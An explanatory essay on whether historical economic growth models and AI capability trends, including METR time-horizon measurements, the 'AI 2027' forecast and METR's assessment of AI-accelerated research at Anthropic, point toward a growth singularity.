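Hanson's model has thresholds in the past, none of which involves an infinite quantity. The growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 140-fold with industry, and stayed roughly constant between the two. Sandberg notes that no other model he reviewed contains several past singularities. Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

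To date the next switch, Hanson assumed that the dominant mode doubles a similar number of times in each era. The farming mode doubled about 7.6 times between 4856 BC and 2020, and the hunting mode about 8.9 times before that. If the industrial mode also doubles 7.6 or 8.9 times, at 6.3 years each, a new mode takes over in about 2067 or 2075. Hanson added a third case, which gives 2120, from the size of animal brains, which had doubled some 16 times since animals first became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago. He also assumed that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones, so the economy would double every one to three weeks.

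Two completed eras are a very small sample, and the predicted date of the next era depends on what one counts. When Hanson counted doublings of total output instead of doublings of the dominant mode, the same model put the next era in 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed. He also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The industrial doubling time hardly changed, but the date when industry starts to dominate moved from 2020 to 2060, which would delay the next era by about as much. He concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth rates. Yet his growth rate for the next era also varied between versions of the work. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave a doubling time of one month to four years, while another version of the paper's abstract has it "measured in days, not years".

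The years since 2000 are a better test of Hanson's model, because he could not have fitted it to them. His parameters imply that output would have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's data it only doubled. They also imply growth of nearly 6% in 2026, while world growth in the mid-2020s has been closer to 3%. Growth rises throughout this period in Hanson's model, so the slower growth since about 1970 can fit the model only as a temporary fluctuation.

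### Curves that become infinite

Johansen and Sornette started from the hyperbolic rule that von Foerster had used and added a wave:

p(t) = A + B(T − t)^z + C(T − t)^z cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ).

Because the exponent z is negative, p becomes infinite at T. The wave repeats in the logarithm of the time remaining, so each cycle is about 2.8 times shorter than the last. If one cycle took 280 years, the next would take 100 and the one after that 36. The formula came from physics, where similar patterns appear before a stressed material breaks. Both men had applied it to stock-market crashes.

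Their date of 2052 comes from population data, not output. The population fit gave a blow-up in 2078 without the wave, and in 2056 with it, with a second solution at 2079. They then repeated the fit with a few data points removed from either end and got 2052 ± 10, after excluding the version that stopped in 1970, which was inconsistent with the others. For world output they chose the date T themselves, trying 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found the fit quite satisfactory each time. Only two American share indices had records long enough to estimate a date, and the simple curve gave 2067 or 2068. A more elaborate curve for the Dow Jones index gave 2053, but they had rejected most of the fits because their parameters fell outside a range chosen in advance.

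Johansen and Sornette also used the Dow Jones fit to forecast that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking extrapolation near the singularity with a "hand-full of salt". The index ended 2020 at about 30,600, first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, and was far below 100,000 in 2026.

They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and argued that this was to be expected near a singularity. Friction and the finite size of any real system keep the peak from being infinite, just as air resistance and contact with the table stop a spinning coin as its wobble speeds up. On this view, humanity had already entered the transition. The slowdown began about 80 years before the predicted date, which they describe as only 4% of the period they studied. But an error of 80 years makes the date useless for predicting whether growth will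 speed up or slow down within a person's lifetime.

Roodman wanted to include chance. Plagues, wars and inventions push output off any smooth curve, and their effects persist because a smaller economy then grows more slowly. He therefore used the mathematics of random processes that economists use to price stock options. In his model, output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks constantly push it up or down. He fitted the model to the data, then simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BC and 10,000 futures from actual output in 2019. Output becomes infinite in 1527 in the median history. For the simulations from 2019, the median year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

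The stated uncertainty includes random shocks and imprecise parameters, but Roodman says it leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. He tested the structure by fitting the model to the data before each date and checking where the next actual figure ranked among the simulated ones. If the model were right, these ranks should be spread evenly from low to high. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 ranked low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier history suggested, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

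The gap has probably widened since. Roodman's smooth curve through the data puts output at $500 trillion ten years before the 2047 blow-up and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, so output grows roughly as 1/(2047 − t)^1.8, where t is the year. That implies growth of about 9% in 2026, three times the actual rate. Bellina and colleagues found a similar curve, with an exponent of 2, in world output since the year 700.

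Roodman also showed that standard economics can produce such a curve. Suppose output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology, and that all four start at 1. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles. If it doubles technology too, each input becomes twice as productive and output quadruples. Investment in the next generation is then four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Growth does not accelerate this way in conventional models because technology improves at a fixed rate however much people spend on research. Roodman considers that fixed rate implausible, but his alternative is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy may diverge sharply from its present path, possibly downwards.

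### How much the ancient figures can show

The case for a single accelerating curve is much weaker if the early data are unreliable. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found that Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to trace back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Several archaeological data sets did not clearly show the pattern, and the best of them were weakly in tension with it. Growth did rise around the Industrial Revolution, but in his view a one-off transition explains that at least as well as ten thousand years of hyperbolic growth.

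Many of these studies use population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Roodman quotes as saying, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that whether the growth rate rose with output at all matters more than whether it was exactly proportional to output. If the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is output, then for any B above zero output would become infinite in finite time. Garfinkel was mainly testing B = 1, while Roodman's estimate for the period since 10,000 BC is about 0.55. Another commenter agreed that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for year 1 would remove the acceleration. But the same commenter argued that a sequence of separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters and fits very badly after 1500,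 where the data are best.

Output accelerated from about 1500 into the twentieth century, however the ancient figures are interpreted. Four or five centuries of acceleration followed by decades of steadier growth could be an interrupted hyperbola or a single transition that has finished. These interpretations have very different implications for the future. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating either one.

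### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus avoided the problem of ancient data by asking what the modern economy would look like if a singularity were approaching. He defined a singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly, and distinguished two ways the economy could reach it.

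One way computing could speed up economic growth is through demand, if people spend so much more on it as it gets cheaper that its share of the economy rises. If productivity rises by 10% a year in computing and by 1% elsewhere, overall growth is about 1.5% when computing is 5% of the economy and 5.5% when it is half. The opposite happened to farming, which became far more productive but shrank as a share of spending because people wanted only so much food. Nordhaus found no sign that consumers were shifting their spending towards information goods strongly enough to speed up growth.

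The other way growth could accelerate is through supply, when firms use computers in place of workers. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the number of workers is constant and technology makes capital 10% more effective every year. Capital can also replace labour fairly easily, so it earns a growing share of income and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus derived six predictions from this kind of model, and the data contradicted four of them. The shares of capital and of information capital were rising as predicted, but so slowly that he put a singularity at least a century away.

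The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs some of these tests every month on American data. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* uses 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's six. The last column below gives its readings of 1 July 2026.

| Nordhaus's prediction | Nordhaus's result | Stanford reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Failed | Dropped as too hard to measure regularly |
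| Productivity growth rises | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises relative to output | Failed | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Passed | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| More productivity growth goes uncounted | Failed | Dropped for lack of regular data |

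Of the 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Nordhaus found much the same pattern, in which the composition of capital and income is changing but growth is not.

The lab simulates how each indicator would have varied if its trend had stopped in 2010, and calls the evidence "strong" if the latest figure is higher than 95% of the simulations. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were already rising, and the lab describes them as continuing their historical trends. An indicator can therefore reach the top category without having sped up since modern AI arrived.

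The lab's reason for dropping the capital-to-output test also makes Nordhaus's failed result on that test weaker evidence against a singularity. Once machines no longer need workers, each unit of capital could produce more and more output, so the ratio of capital to output might fall during a real singularity. Suppose output is A × K, where K is capital and A is its productivity, and people invest a fixed share s of output. Capital then grows at a rate of s × A. If A rises by 10% a year, so does this growth rate. Growth is then double exponential, which is explosive but never infinite, while the ratio of capital to output, 1/A, falls steadily.

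### Bottlenecks

Much of the economic debate about AI concerns whether the economy can ever reach that state. The main argument that it can is that machines could replace people in the old feedback loop between ideas and output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), argues that output can accelerate if people can accumulate every important input, including the equivalent of labour, by investing in it. The report dates the break in the human version of the loop to about 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. It acknowledges the objection that growth of 30% a year, which would double output in under three years, is far outside anything on record, but responds that growth has risen enormously before and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

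The most important objection is that the tasks hardest to automate may limit total output. Suppose every product requires a fixed mix of tasks, and that tasks no machine can do take up 10% of people's working time. If machines did the other 90% instantly and for free, everyone could move to the remaining tasks, and output would rise tenfold and then stop growing, even if the machines became faster. Automating 99% of the work would raise the limit to a hundredfold. Progress in AI therefore increases output only as quickly as it shrinks the share of work that people must do.

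Most real production is less rigid, because people can substitute some tasks for others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. As an input gets cheaper, its share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The next table shows an economy with a fixed number of workers, in which machine input grows by 10% a year and initially accounts for 10% of income. It assumes no reinvestment in order to isolate the effect of substitution.

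| Elasticity | Growth at the start | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Output after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 11.8 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1% | almost zero | almost zero | 1.1 |

Nordhaus's simulation uses the elasticity of 1.25. All three economies start with the same growth rate and the same progress in machines, so early growth figures can't distinguish them. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise by more than about 11%, because human work becomes the bottleneck.

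Past estimates of this elasticity may be a poor guide, though, because they come from machines that could do only some tasks. A machine that could do everything a worker does would by definition be a substitute for the worker, and the bottleneck would move to energy, materials, land or the time experiments take. The bottleneck argument is thus strongest while there are still tasks machines can't do, and it can't be used to estimate when they will be able to do them all. Its most useful prediction is that growth could stay ordinary through a long period of rapid automation and then change considerably when machines take over the last important tasks.

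The Stanford tracker measures this by following a dollar of spending through the whole supply chain and calculating how much of it goes to owners of capital instead of workers. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no human labour at any stage. In electronics manufacturing, where this might start, the share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century. By this measure, computer production still depends on workers as much as it did before the AI boom.

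### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Some economists nevertheless believe, based on American productivity figures, that a change has begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view of Stanford lab director Erik Brynjolfsson that productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". The phrase refers to the productivity J-curve. When firms adopt a major new technology, they first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which statisticians mostly count as a cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity dips, and rises only when the new methods start to produce results.

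*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disputes this reading. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it can rise because output grows quickly or because hours fall. The paper finds that the recent improvement came from falling hours, as in the 2009 recession. In the 1990s boom, output growth drove the gains from the first year. Even between 1987 and 1995, when personal computers were common but had not yet transformed the productivity figures, output grew by about 3% a year and hours were rising.

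Falling hours do not rule out AI as the cause, since AI might replace workers. But an approaching singularity should also raise output, and in the Stanford tracker's July reading, output growth was around its historical average and labour productivity growth showed "no break from recent levels". Doubling productivity growth in one year would also be a modest change compared with the thresholds in these models. Even if the faster rate lasted, American growth would remain within its twentieth-century range.

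Limited use may explain part of this. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it daily.

### Whether growth figures could hide a threshold

A threshold in economic output would soon be visible, but its cause could go unnoticed for years. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is 3.1% at first and only 3.7% after three years, a rise nobody would notice among ordinary fluctuations. It reaches 5.6% after five years and 12% after seven. A commenter on Garfinkel's post describes the same process and estimates that an automated sector doubling every one to two years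 would add about five percentage points to growth by the time it reached a tenth of the economy.

Hanson's simulated transition is even more abrupt. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, for example from 5% to 5.3%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore equally compatible with the start of such a transition and with nothing unusual happening. To tell the two apart early, one would have to look for a small sector that grows very fast without slowing down as it gets bigger. Most fast-growing industries slow down, because they depend on the rest of the economy for customers and supplies.

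Gains could also go unrecorded, because national accounts mostly measure what people pay for and miss much of the value of free or improved services. This gap could hide a modest acceleration but hardly an explosion. If American output, at roughly $30 trillion a year, were really growing by 10% annually while the accounts showed 3%, statisticians would be missing about $2 trillion of additional output every year.

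Financial markets might react before output rises. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher interest rates after inflation. An earlier version of the Stanford tracker listed these rates as neutral. By July 2026 they were listed as mild evidence of faster growth ahead, though government borrowing can also push them up.

Investment has changed much more. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on buildings and equipment in 2025, with forecasts of about double that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and use the spending to infer what the firms expect. In their model, the spending corresponds to a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They then consider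 two years, each with a 50% chance of another boom of the same size, which gives a 25% chance of two more booms and a 25% chance of none. The method measures the beliefs of a few firms about one sector, and spending would be just as high if those beliefs were wrong.

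## Computing power and AI capability

Much of that investment buys computing power, the subject of Kurzweil's best-known chart of accelerating change. Researchers have since measured what AI systems can do and how much they speed up the development of their successors. These measurements bear more directly on an intelligence explosion than his chart does.

### Kurzweil's curve of computing per dollar

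For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 famous calculators and computers, from the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his day. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upward. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. This trend led him to prefer a double exponential.

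The 49 machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and he expected a sixth technology to continue the curve.

A curve with one or two bends would also produce three falling doubling times, so they do not establish a double exponential. In an earlier paper, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical parts.

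Later data fit the double exponential badly. If the growth rate tripled between the 1930s and 2000 and kept rising at that pace, the doubling time should have been about ten months in the early 2010s. In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems. They found that the calculations per second a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, or about every two years for the processors popular in machine learning. Over fifteen years, performance per dollar grows about 33,000-fold if it doubles every year, but 64-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. Chips have gained more than this on the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks, but part of that gain comes from using fewer digits, and engineers can't keep reducing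 the number of digits indefinitely.

To predict when machines will become more intelligent than people, a forecaster needs to know how much computing that intelligence requires, as well as how fast computing power will grow. The two camps at Vinge's 1992 workshop disagreed about the requirement by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, which would take 23 years at Kurzweil's rate and nearly 60 at the later one. Better software also lowers the requirement by getting more out of the same chips. Researchers often combine hardware and software into "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the software's efficiency. But effective compute measures only the inputs to an AI system, and locating a threshold in ability requires testing what the system can do.

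### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely cited tests come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on research and software tasks, had AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer.

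The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off. When t equals h, P is one half. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those figures imply that b is about 0.8. By the same formula, GPT-5 would still complete about one in eight tasks ten times as long as its horizon. So the horizon is a point on a gentle slope, and a system doesn't suddenly start to fail there.

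Long tasks are the hardest to measure, because few experts will spend days on a test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. The best system in that update, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

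The next model soon reached the limits of the enlarged set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she considered that much too conservative.

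METR therefore built a new set with much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours for the best public models, up from about an hour in March 2025. That increase is 4.75 doublings, which would take about 17 months at that rate, so the figures are consistent.

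### One exponential, a bend or a shrinking doubling time

In March 2025, METR had reported a doubling time of about seven months, nearly twice as long. The table gives the doubling times, in days, that METR published in January 2026 for its original and enlarged task sets, with 95% intervals where it reported them.

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
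| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

A single exponential no longer fits METR's measurements. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from one hour in March 2025, it would have been less than nine hours by November 2026, a third of the measured value.

It is harder to tell whether the slope changed once or the doubling time keeps shrinking. Both would produce the pattern in the table, because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow early years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which look like steady shrinkage.

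The November estimate suggests that the doubling time shortened once rather than continuously. At 3.6 months, or about 110 days, it is almost the same as the 109 days estimated from METR's original tasks for the period since 2024, and longer than the 89 days estimated from the enlarged set. If the doubling time had kept shrinking through 2026, the November estimate should have been shorter than both. The comparison is imperfect, because changing the tasks in January had moved the estimate by 20 days without any change in the AI systems.

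The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, has also started to rise faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) notes that Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024. In 2024 developers also began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This new training method could plausibly explain a single change in slope, but not why the slope would keep changing.

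Part of the bend in METR's data may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A system could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, was much harder. METR estimates a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. The leading systems therefore crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in the same years that growth seemed to speed up. This can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which is all above that range.

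Errors in the human task times can shift METR's time horizons substantially while barely changing their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those times to the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

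A bigger uncertainty is how far any of these horizons apply outside the tests. METR's main tasks have answers that a program can check, and developers can train AI systems directly on such problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November update that require judgement. AI systems designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

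Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures released by OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The ratios are rough because Naam converts ECI scores into horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, and because real work includes unclear or impossible requests, which lower the success rate at every task length. But the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to assume a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job.

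### The "AI 2027" curve

The best-known forecast that uses a shrinking doubling time is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote its model of when AI would match the best human programmers. In some runs of the model the time horizon grows exponentially, and in others each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. One of their arguments for the faster curve was that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the one before. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs to learn little more to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new abilities.

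Let the first doubling take T0 months and let each later one take q times as long as the one before, with q = 0.9. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

T0 + T0q + T0q^2 + ... + T0q^(n−1) = T0(1 − q^n)/(1 − q).

As n increases, q^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T0/(1 − q), which is ten times T0 when q = 0.9. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 becomes infinite in December 2028. The table shows this curve, starting from a horizon of one hour and counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

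| Doublings | Horizon | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | Month 18 | Month 23 |
| 10 | half a working year | Month 29 | Month 45 |
| 20 | 520 working years | Month 40 | Month 90 |
| 40 | 550 million working years | Month 44 | Month 180 |
| Unlimited | infinite | Month 45 | never |

Solving the series for the horizon H after t months gives

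H = H0 × (45/(45 − t))^6.6,

where H0 is the starting horizon. This is a hyperbola, and it corresponds to the growth rule dH/dt = kH^r with r of about 1.15. The doubling times meet Ord's Zeno condition, because they add up to a finite total.

The date when the curve becomes infinite depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a 5% reduction, the date is September 2032, after 90 months, and with a 15% reduction it is September 2027, after 30 months.

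One objection to the model, made by the pseudonymous physicist titotal in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), was that its result barely depends on how capable AI is today. The blow-up date does not depend on the starting horizon H0 at all. Suppose AI systems in March 2025 had a horizon of one second instead of one hour. With a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months, they would reach a horizon of half a working year 53 months later than in the table. On the "AI 2027" curve, they would reach it only 11 months later.

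titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's historical data poorly, that the authors had given too little justification for choosing it, and that a graph they had circulated showed a different curve from the one in the model. A commenter on tdo's thread read that kind of graph as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, ten times GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours. If its two horizons differed by the same ratio as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was about an hour.

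In a published reply, Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. An AI system that could do everything a person can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon on METR's measure. If such a system is possible, the horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen under exponential growth. This is a fair argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but it doesn't support 10% over any other figure or show that the change has begun.

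At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this approach with the AI Futures Model. In the new model, the horizon depends on effective compute rather than the date, so a slowdown in chip production would delay its growth. The model also includes a feedback loop in which AI's contribution to research affects software quality. One of METR's researchers published a simplified version, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. The model is easier to check because it separates its inputs, and observers can measure the growth of computing power and the speed of research directly.

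METR's later data do not settle whether the 2025 curve was right. The measured horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours, which would take 17.1 months with a fixed doubling time of 3.6 months and 17.7 months on the curve in the table. By the end of that period, the next doubling should take 3.6 months at the fixed rate and 2.7 months on the curve, a difference of less than four weeks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings.

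### Five hyperbolas and one date

In February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen published a half-joking attempt to calculate the date of the singularity from data on AI. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted the hyperbola k/(T − t) + c to five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from an AI model
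- the time between major model releases
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months
- the share of code that programmers' AI assistants write

For each measure, Pedersen tried a range of dates T and looked for one that fitted better than its neighbours. If a series is a straight line, the fit keeps improving as T moves further into the future, so there is no best date. Four of the five measures behaved this way. Only the count of papers on emergence gave a date, a Tuesday in 2034. When a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the MMLU series had no influence on the result.

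Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. The paper count does measure attention, and it depends on how many researchers there are and which words are in fashion. But the other four series don't show constant improvement. Pedersen fitted the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they could never approach infinity. The series on AI-written code has only two points, which a curve that approaches infinity can fit perfectly. If the time between releases falls along a straight line, it reaches zero on a finite date, when the number of releases per year would become infinite.

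The test also can't distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential. Dividing the rate at which a curve's slope changes by the slope itself gives 2/(T − t) for Pedersen's hyperbola and 0.69/d for an exponential with doubling time d. The two are equal when T − t is 2.9d, so someone who fits the hyperbola to a short stretch of exponential data will find a best-fitting date about 2.9 doubling times after the middle of the data. Repeating the fit some years later will give a later date. The count of papers may have grown exponentially, in which case the 2034 date reflects when Pedersen collected the data more than what will happen in the future.

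Pedersen discusses most of these weaknesses, including the dependence on a single data series. The post is a useful parody of more serious work because it follows a reasonable-looking procedure and reports a precise date with a confidence interval.

### How far AI has sped up AI research

Capability curves measure the output of AI development but don't show whether AI is speeding it up. In autumn 2026, researchers published the first substantial measurements, from inside a leading company, of how AI affects the pace of development.

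*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by METR, conducted between August and October, of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The METR team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Their main public measure was a version of the ECI that Anthropic calculates for its own models.

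The range around that estimate is wide. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica, the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

The METR team were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before.

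Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's estimates had been rising towards the same figure. Mowshowitz lists earlier estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from the documents that accompany its models. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely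 too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition, while Cotra, who did not work on the METR study, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These thresholds are useful because they were stated in advance, but the company chose the number 2 for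 its own purposes, and growth isn't known to behave differently at that point.

The timing has a rival explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants for that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, as one would expect if Anthropic adopted the same training method on a large scale a year later. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It conflicts with the 80% figure for the present, and the evidence for that figure is redacted.

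The shape of the trend is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump would coincide with Anthropic's introduction of Mythos, a larger family of models. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone. But a jump with a smaller change in slope would leave less for AI assistance to explain.

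### What a twofold speed-up implies about researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Effective compute grows because companies buy more chips and because researchers improve the software. If growth from chips stays the same, growth from software has to triple for the total to double, assuming the two originally contributed equally. If software originally contributed two thirds, its growth has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's share and uses a range of 2 to 3.

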